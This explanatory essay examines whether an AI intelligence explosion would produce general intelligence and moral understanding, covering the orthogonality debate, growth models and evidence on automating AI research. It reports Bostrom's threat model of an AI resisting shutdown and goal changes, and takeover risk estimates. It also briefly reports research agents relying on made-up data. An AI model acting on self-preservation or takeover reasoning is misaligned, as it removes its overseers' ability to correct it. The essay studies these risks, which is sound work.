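# Would a rapid intelligence explosion produce general intelligence, and would that bring moral understanding?

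## What is the argument from a fast jump in AI to moral understanding?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises ever faster. Much of the worry that AI might destroy humanity grew out of that idea. In the feared scenario, a company builds a system that is good at AI research, the system helps to build a better one, and within months or a few years there is a machine far more capable than any person, with goals that nobody chose carefully enough. Some writers find hope in the same scenario. They argue that a machine produced by an intelligence explosion would be good at reasoning in general, including about right and wrong. It would therefore understand why it shouldn't kill everyone, and it might act on that understanding.

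The clearest statement of this argument is in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog (2023). The orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that a mind could have any goal, however intelligent it is. Adelstein complains that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, take the thesis for granted. He thinks it might be true, but gives the argument about fast jumps as one reason it isn't obvious.

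### Explosions and general ability

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes in full. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He was hopeful about the explosion, and began his abstract by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

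The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe, describes a version of the loop that starts with a less capable machine. Suppose engineers build a machine that is better than people at designing AI. It can then improve its own intelligence faster than they could, and each improvement makes it better at making the next, until it is vastly smarter than anyone alive. This machine needs only one superhuman skill at the start, whereas Good's is general by definition because it outdoes everyone at everything before the explosion begins. Anyone who argues from MIRI's version therefore has to explain how the machine gains its other skills.

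Narrow ability is skill in one domain that does not carry over to others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could not apply its chess skill to anything else. General ability extends across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. MIRI gives the example of humans, who cope with cities and outer space although evolution could not have prepared them for either. To count as more intelligent than humans in this sense, a machine would have to achieve its goals more effectively than people do and in a wider range of environments. This includes handling people as well as doing science.

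A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. An early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which MIRI adopts, lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which such a system would excel. Wisdom seems to include some sense of what is worth doing. But when Bostrom wrote about what superintelligent machines would want, he used "intelligence" in a much narrower sense, and a good deal of the later dispute comes from the difference between the two senses.

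### Goals, and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal because they want it for what it buys.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, took intelligence to be roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. That skill does not settle what the ends should be. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might not have enough memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire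 to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom gives this example along with machines that count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi forever. He thinks such simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

A second thesis, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, explains why the paperclip machine is frightening. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Even without malice, the machine has a reason to stay in existence, since it can't make paperclips otherwise, and to prevent anyone from changing its final goal, since a version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. The people who might switch it off or rewrite it are also made of matter that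 it could use.

Bostrom anticipated the objection that such an intelligent machine could see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. He replied that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality and still lack whatever other faculty it takes to grasp them. Such an agent would not be fully rational, but it would still be extremely good at getting what it wanted.

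### Adelstein's reply

Adelstein begins from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is true, he argues, a sufficiently intelligent system would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it were also fully rational, it would change its goals accordingly. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday to suggest that some final preferences are irrational and that a rational agent would drop them.

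Most of the rest of the essay answers objections, such as that realism may be false, that the machine may not be conscious and so may never find out what pleasure is like, and that some psychopaths are clever. He brings up the fast jump when answering an objection very close to Bostrom's point, that a superintelligence might gain only instrumental rationality. It would then become superb at reaching its goals but no better at working out which goals are worth having.

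Adelstein grants that this could happen, but he gives three reasons why he doesn't think it is the most likely outcome. The first is that in the main scenarios where AI becomes dangerous, he writes, it "fooms out of control", where "foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway explosion. The AI becomes very generally intelligent in a short time, rather than gaining separate capacities one by one. Such a system can reason about domains nobody prepared it for, including morality. On his account, instrumental rationality is only a part of general rationality. He thinks expecting a system to have that part without the rest is as arbitrary as expecting one to reason well about everything except black holes.

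Adelstein's other two reasons don't depend on speed. The first is that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet they ended up with reasoning powers general enough to work out moral truths. He adds that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, discussed ethics as coherently as anything else. The second is that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know mathematics and truths about what is possible and impossible, such as that there can't be a married bachelor. One doesn't find these truths by looking at the physical world, and if a machine can discover them, he sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral facts too.

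Set out in steps, the argument from a fast jump runs like this:

1. The main scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous are intelligence explosions.
2. An intelligence explosion yields general ability, and not a pile of separate skills.
3. General ability includes moral understanding, the ability to judge correctly, or as well as thoughtful people do, what is right and why.
4. A rational system acts on what it understands.
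5. So the systems that are dangerous because of their power are less likely to have terrible goals than one would otherwise suppose.

Adelstein states the first three steps in a few sentences. He defends the fourth elsewhere in the essay, against the view, associated with David Hume, that a belief can't move anyone to act without an existing desire. The list doesn't include moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, as a separate step because steps 3 and 4 rely on it. If there are no moral truths, general reasoning can't discover any, though a machine might still understand morality in the weaker sense of judging as well as thoughtful people do.

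The argument also needs all four premises to be true, so doubts about them compound. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. These figures are only an illustration, and Adelstein doesn't give probabilities for the separate premises. The total chance of a good outcome could be higher than 41%, since an AI might have decent goals for another reason, such as good training by its developers.

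### How confident Adelstein is

Adelstein assigns probabilities to several of the larger claims. He thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true. He then adds a wager that if realism is false, nothing really matters, so we lose nothing by acting as though it were true. He "conservatively" gives this argument a 50% chance of being right. The chance that realism is false and the wager also fails is then 15% × 50%, or 7.5%. The remaining 92.5% is the chance that either realism is true or the wager works, though he mistakenly describes it as the chance that realism is true.

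His credence in the orthogonality thesis is near 50%, and he puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%, so he is still worried. He concedes that his philosophical assumptions are controversial and calls that a good reason not to be complacent. He most wants to persuade people who are almost sure of catastrophe. He thinks someone who starts out 99% certain that everyone will die, and then finds these views plausible, should drop to about 50%. His reasoning seems to be that even if every other safeguard fails, there is roughly an even chance that the machine reasons its way out of its bad goals. He also wants far more research on the risks.

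He has since become more optimistic, for different reasons. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is his later review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. There he puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6%. (He gives another 8% or so to people using AI to bring about something similar, which is a different 8% from the one in 2023.) He reaches the 2.6% by multiplying five estimates:

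- 90% that people build superintelligent agents;
- 30% that ordinary training fails to give those agents acceptable goals;
- 30% that more sophisticated methods fail as well;
- 40% that nobody shuts the technology down after some alarming near miss;
- 80% that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone.

The five do not include the possibility that a superintelligence might reason its way to good goals. In a footnote, he now calls foom, the explosion in his argument's first premise, "pretty unlikely", although he expects AI to speed up AI progress. He still thinks that AI might kill everyone.

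In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, goes through the five estimates and objects to the method. If you split any prediction into enough stages and give each a middling probability, the product will be small. He argues that people who do this tend to update too little on the assumption that the earlier stages have gone badly, and forget that the same outcome could happen in other ways. The same caution applies to the 41% above, where multiplying lowers the probability of the hopeful conclusion instead of the gloomy one.

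### "Could exist" and "would probably exist"

People use "orthogonality thesis" for at least two claims. One is that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. Another is that if people build a superintelligence, its intelligence will do little to make its goals good.

Bostrom meant the first. He adds in a footnote that nearly any pairing of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style entry he edited with others, likewise treats the thesis as a claim about the whole space of possible designs, so one example is enough to make it true.

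Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is only that some possible agent maximises paperclips. The strong form is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needn't be any more twisted or less efficient than a person who makes them for money. To support this, he imagines aliens who offer a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and the agent would face the same practical problem. Even the strong form implies nothing about which designs researchers will choose. Yudkowsky still concludes that if people try to build a nice AI and get it wrong, they shouldn't count on the AI deciding to be nice by itself.

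The two claims are easy to confuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers rough evidence that people do confuse them. In one small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical connection". The post's main point, which doesn't depend on the polls, is that an argument that a hostile superintelligence is possible is hardly any evidence about how likely one is. Intelligence and goals might be strongly linked in practice for many reasons, the most mundane being that nearly every developer wants an AI that doesn't kill people.

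Adelstein is arguing about likelihood. He grants that one can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. One can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but nobody would expect to get that being by building something far cleverer than any human. He asks whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would, in becoming that smart, work out that some things aren't worth doing. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the essay makes a similar distinction, saying that the thesis is obviously true about what someone could build in principle but obviously false in practice, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others.

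The sentence Adelstein quotes as his target, from Bostrom, is about possibility. His 50% makes more sense as a credence in what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom he quotes at the top of the essay, calls the "practical version" of the thesis. If the argument from a fast jump works, a paperclip maximiser could still exist, but an explosion would be less likely to produce one.

### What each step depends on

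The first premise, that the main dangers are explosions, depends partly on how an explosion would work and how fast it could go, and growth models differ on that. It also depends on whether AI could be dangerous without an explosion. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares's core argument doesn't depend on the speed of the change.

When AI takes over AI research, systems might get better at nearly everything, which would give them general ability, or they might get better mainly at the research itself. Checking whether the abilities of existing models rise together is a partial test of which would happen.

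The argument also assumes that a system with general ability would understand morality, though it might be very capable in other areas and not in this one. A system that did understand morality might still not care about it, and the fourth premise is that a rational system would. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is reassuring only if moral understanding comes early enough, because a system might gain the power to do irreversible harm some time before it works out that the harm is wrong.

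## How would an intelligence explosion work, and how fast could it be?

Adelstein's argument starts from an intelligence explosion, which would begin with a company whose AI can do part of the company's research. People and copies of the AI look for improvements, such as a more efficient way to train the next model or a better choice of training data. They test their ideas in small experiments, discard most of them, and use the rest in the next big training run. The company then uses the resulting model in its research. If the new model can do more of the work than the old one, or do it better or more cheaply, the next improvements should come sooner or be larger.

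This loop doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement usually takes more work than the last. Progress keeps speeding up only if AI gets better at research fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, progress slows down even with the AI's help.

The loop could also involve hardware, with AI designing better chips. But chip factories take years to build, so people who expect a very fast explosion mostly expect it to come from software. A software intelligence explosion is one that sustains itself with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers.

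### The early disagreement about speed

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the likely speed of an intelligence explosion in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as how much thinking ability an AI gains from the thought it puts into improving AI.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction dies away, and if it leads to more than one, the reaction grows by itself. Fermi's team reached an average of 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. It doubled that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons are released late. If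 the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 without the late ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction depended on how long each generation took as well as on how many new neutrons each neutron led to.

Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes for AI. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. Engineers could build millions of artificial John von Neumanns, but together they would achieve only a little more than one could alone.

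He attributes the "intelligence combustion" view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. On this view, AI speeds up growth gradually. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of total progress, so none would get far ahead of the others. Hanson still predicted that the economy would eventually double in between a month and a year, compared with roughly twenty years now.

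Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. Humans have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains or rewrite how their neurons work. He argues that an AI could do the equivalent by improving its own software or buying or stealing more hardware. He also argues from evolution that returns on intelligence don't fall off sharply, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. He admits this is a great oversimplification. The argument also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may differ a lot from how hard it is for engineers to improve software.

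### The growth equation

More recent work borrows its mathematics from the economics of growth. The usual starting point is this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of how capable AI is, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly a more capable AI speeds up further progress. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast.

If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, A still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would take a finite time. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which A would have passed every finite level. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in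 the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. The equation would stop describing what happens at some point before that date.

Suppose k is 1 per year and, to keep the arithmetic simple, A starts at e (about 2.72). The table also includes a rule outside the r family, in which progress is proportional to A times its natural logarithm.

| Speed of progress | A after one year | A after two years |
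|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 (r = 0.5) | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| A (r = 1) | 7.4 | 20 |
| A log A | 15 | about 1,600 |
| A^1.5 (r = 1.5) | 88 | past the asymptote, at about 1.2 years |

When r = 1.5, the equation implies that 1/√A falls by exactly 0.5 a year. It starts at about 0.607, so after one year it is about 0.107 and A is about 88. Most of the growth comes right at the end. A is about 310 after 1.1 years and about 23,000 after 1.2, and it becomes infinite after about 1.21 years, when 1/√A reaches zero.

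An asymptote can be far away, however. If k were 0.1 instead of 1, everything in the table would take ten times as long, and the asymptote would be twelve years away. Exponential growth with a large k could easily outpace that for years. So a model in which r is above 1 shows that progress would keep accelerating, but not that AI would go far beyond human ability within months.

The value of r depends on the balance between research ability and the difficulty of finding ideas. Many modellers use an equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed, L is constant, so progress varies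 only with A^(1−β) and growth is slower than exponential.

Now suppose AI does the research, and let A measure how much research labour it supplies for each unit of computing power. Then L is A multiplied by the amount of computing power, so A enters the equation a second time. Its exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which is r, so r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7, for example, r would be 1.2 if β were 0.5 and 0.8 if β were 0.9. A small error in measuring λ or β can therefore change whether the equation predicts an explosion.

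### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. When progress is proportional to A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. In the table, log A starts at 1 and reaches e after a year, so A reaches e^e, about 15. A outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite on every future date. Progress might follow this rule if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of that number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same rule because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

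On its own this would matter little, since even A^1.001 gives an asymptote. Ord's more important objection is that the usual equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies improve their systems in steps. Researchers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

If every trip takes at least some minimum time, say a week, only a limited number fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains are. If improvements in the r = 1.5 example arrive only once every three months, each as large as three months' progress at the speed set by the previous model, A reaches about 16 after one year, instead of 88, and about 1,200 after two years. Growth is still faster than exponential, but it no longer has an asymptote.

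An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. But if successive trips took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. When the times do shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and adding 1 to A on every trip would be enough.

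Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new technology for printing chips can take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slow loops also made progress.

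He suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and growth speeds up. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Later, progress levels off, perhaps because the AI runs short of useful training data or because its basic design reaches its limits. It could level off well below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

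The change could still be unmanageable. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, companies would get through a decade of progress every year. It is also hard to tell from early measurements what kind of growth is under way. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would expect an asymptote, but this pattern would never produce one. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

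### More labour or more intelligence

In the version of the equation where AI does research, A measures efficiency. If A rises a hundredfold, the company can run a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each is no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do both. Still, it leaves what he calls an important gap, since nobody has modelled the increase in intelligence. The gap matters a good deal for Adelstein's argument, which depends on a machine becoming much better at reasoning. A vast number of machines that reason about as well as the old ones wouldn't obviously be enough.

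Modellers have stuck to efficiency partly because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Even in chess, where players have ratings, the shape of the progress curve depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale. But that scale is logarithmic, so the odds of the best program beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Some measures can become infinite after only a small improvement. For example, if a machine's success rate rises from 99.9% to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite. Ord thinks something similar is true of the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer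 task that METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) also thinks the standard model neglects how good the researchers are. In that model, enough weak researchers are equal to one strong researcher, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

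Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and doing the same task better also counts as higher efficiency. In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but research also needs the tasks that people still do, so those limit its speed. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow because the same chips have to cover more work.

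He tests both conditions against recent progress by measuring a return on research for each. A return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles either AI's efficiency or the limit that human-only tasks place on research output, depending on the condition. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

He combines four published estimates and concludes that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The number of research staff at the leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

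Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes slightly under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and leaves out the part that came from more computing power. He estimates the return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

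This calculation assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. That seems doubtful for research. A month-long programming job may well be easier for AI than choosing a promising question, which may take an experienced scientist an afternoon. If some short tasks remain hard for AI because they depend on judgement, the true capability return could be much lower than 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only the return for capability was above 1 in another 37%, only the return for efficiency was in 7%, and neither was in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and the evidence is poor.

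He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The speed of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The estimates he combines range from about 0.09 to 1.17 a year on the logarithmic scale, so better measurements could change the result substantially in either direction.

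The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not what they need for experiments or for training new models. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by such judgement. It always leaves some share of the work to people, which makes it unsuitable for studying research with no humans involved. Its equations are continuous, so it has no generation time. Every explosion in the simulations ends in an asymptote, which Ord's argument suggests real ones would not. The 49% is therefore best read as a rough indication of whether progress would keep accelerating, not of how fast anything would happen.

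### Would computing power hold it back?

If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might end up waiting for their experiments to run. Whether that would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how far they could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. They might design each experiment more carefully, or use small experiments to learn what they would otherwise have to test on a large model. Sceptics reply that ideas often look good on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers would still have to test them on large models eventually.

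Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. Economists measure how easily this can happen with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage caps what even an unlimited number of researchers can get done.

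The simplest version of Whitfill and Wu's model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. But the largest models also grew enormously over the same period. If progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to full size, each experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, the elasticity falls to about zero, and extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as AI improves that human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

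They don't know which version is right, and their data can't be used to settle it. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always uses a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption weakens the pessimistic estimate most, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

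The best guess in a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is that better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of about 10 each year, with a range from 2 to 50. That is faster than some well-known forecasts assumed, and on its own it would make an explosion more likely. But the essay also raises a separate problem with training, because some software improvements pay off mainly in large training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

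If many improvements work like that, some of the apparently steady invention was a few old ideas becoming more useful as companies built bigger models. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would end. The essay tentatively concludes that limits on computing power would prevent a dramatic acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. The limits might not prevent it because much recent progress seems to have come from better training data, which may depend less on the size of the training run. AI systems also improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing power used to train them.

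### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI now does much of the engineering in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company first wrote all their own code, then used short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic also tests its models by having them speed up the code that trains a small language model. Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic says that people at Anthropic now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about where research should go, though no AI yet designs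 its own successor without help.

It is harder to tell whether this automation has sped up AI progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks it has at his company. In a November 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he credited AI's growing role in improving its successors for the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited it for the faster pace of development. But neither article gives a measurement, and some of the gains may come from spending on AI infrastructure, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to reach about $205 billion in 2026.

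Writing code is only one part of AI research, and several groups have tested how well AI does the other parts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. For each of eight AI research problems, the model being tested decided what to try, and the same separate AI always wrote the code and ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem, drawn from 24 experts who worked under the same conditions.

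The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which roughly means it got equally good results with less than half the computing time. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while earlier doublings took 14 months. If the same holds in real research, it would ease the shortage of computing power, because a company that picks its experiments twice as well makes the same progress with half the computing time. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the chance that improving research judgement alone produces an asymptote rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

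There are good reasons to discount that forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, they found no acceleration, with scores doubling every 14.6 months throughout. They also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which most research lacks.

Models look less impressive when they have to judge an experiment before seeing any results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models to read recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than the first experiment each model had written down. In *TasteVal*, the models could correct themselves after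 each experiment, which may explain much of the difference.

Inventing a new method seems harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a model as quickly as possible without internet access. Some were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

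The weaknesses are clearest when nobody has defined success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed and rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but dropped them within the first day because of poor or made-up data. They left more than half of one budget unspent. When their own automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures recorded in the agents' logs don't depend on the reviewers' preferences.

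Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but doubts that it needs to in order to improve itself. He thinks most progress comes from making a working system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. AI could do that for itself, though it would improve more slowly than if it also had original ideas. He gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor with no human involved. But the method he describes depends on making systems bigger, and in a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips stays fixed.

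## Would automating AI research produce general ability?

The growth models track how good AI is at improving AI. Adelstein's second premise is that an intelligence explosion would also produce general ability. He needs this premise because we wouldn't expect a system that was superb at training neural networks but mediocre at everything else to work out that killing people is wrong. How plausible the premise is depends on what kind of machine starts the explosion.

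### General from the start, or only good at AI research

Good defined the machine that starts the explosion as having general ability. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the organisation now called MIRI, did the same when they wrote about the intelligence explosion in 2012. They used "AI" to mean systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In their account, which Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, the feedback loop begins when programmers build "an AI with a better-than-human capacity for AI design". By their definition of "AI", this machine is at least as good as people at nearly everything, as well as better than them at designing AI.

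An explosion that starts from such a machine doesn't have to produce general ability, because the machine already has it. Recent writers mostly assume a less general starting point. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, considers the first systems that can fully automate AI development. Neither starting point requires the AI to be good at anything beyond AI research and development.

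In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers an ability G that lets systems with more of it build systems with even more. Programming might be an example. If G explodes, another ability H will explode too, but only if the two are correlated, meaning that enough extra G always brings some extra H. Anyone who expects general ability to follow would have to show this correlation. Chalmers mentions the ability to do science, to do philosophy, to make weapons, to take over the world and to be happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves as G does, and he thinks it is a substantive question whether each is correlated with an ability that does. He suspects that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate better with calculation than with wisdom. He also warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

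He adds two points that make the condition easier to meet. First, the correlation only has to hold for some type of machine that people could build and that could build more of its own type. Second, a system with more G only has to be better at building systems that have H, even if it lacks H itself. For example, an AI that knew no chemistry could still invent a training method that produced a brilliant chemist.

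### Why general ability might follow

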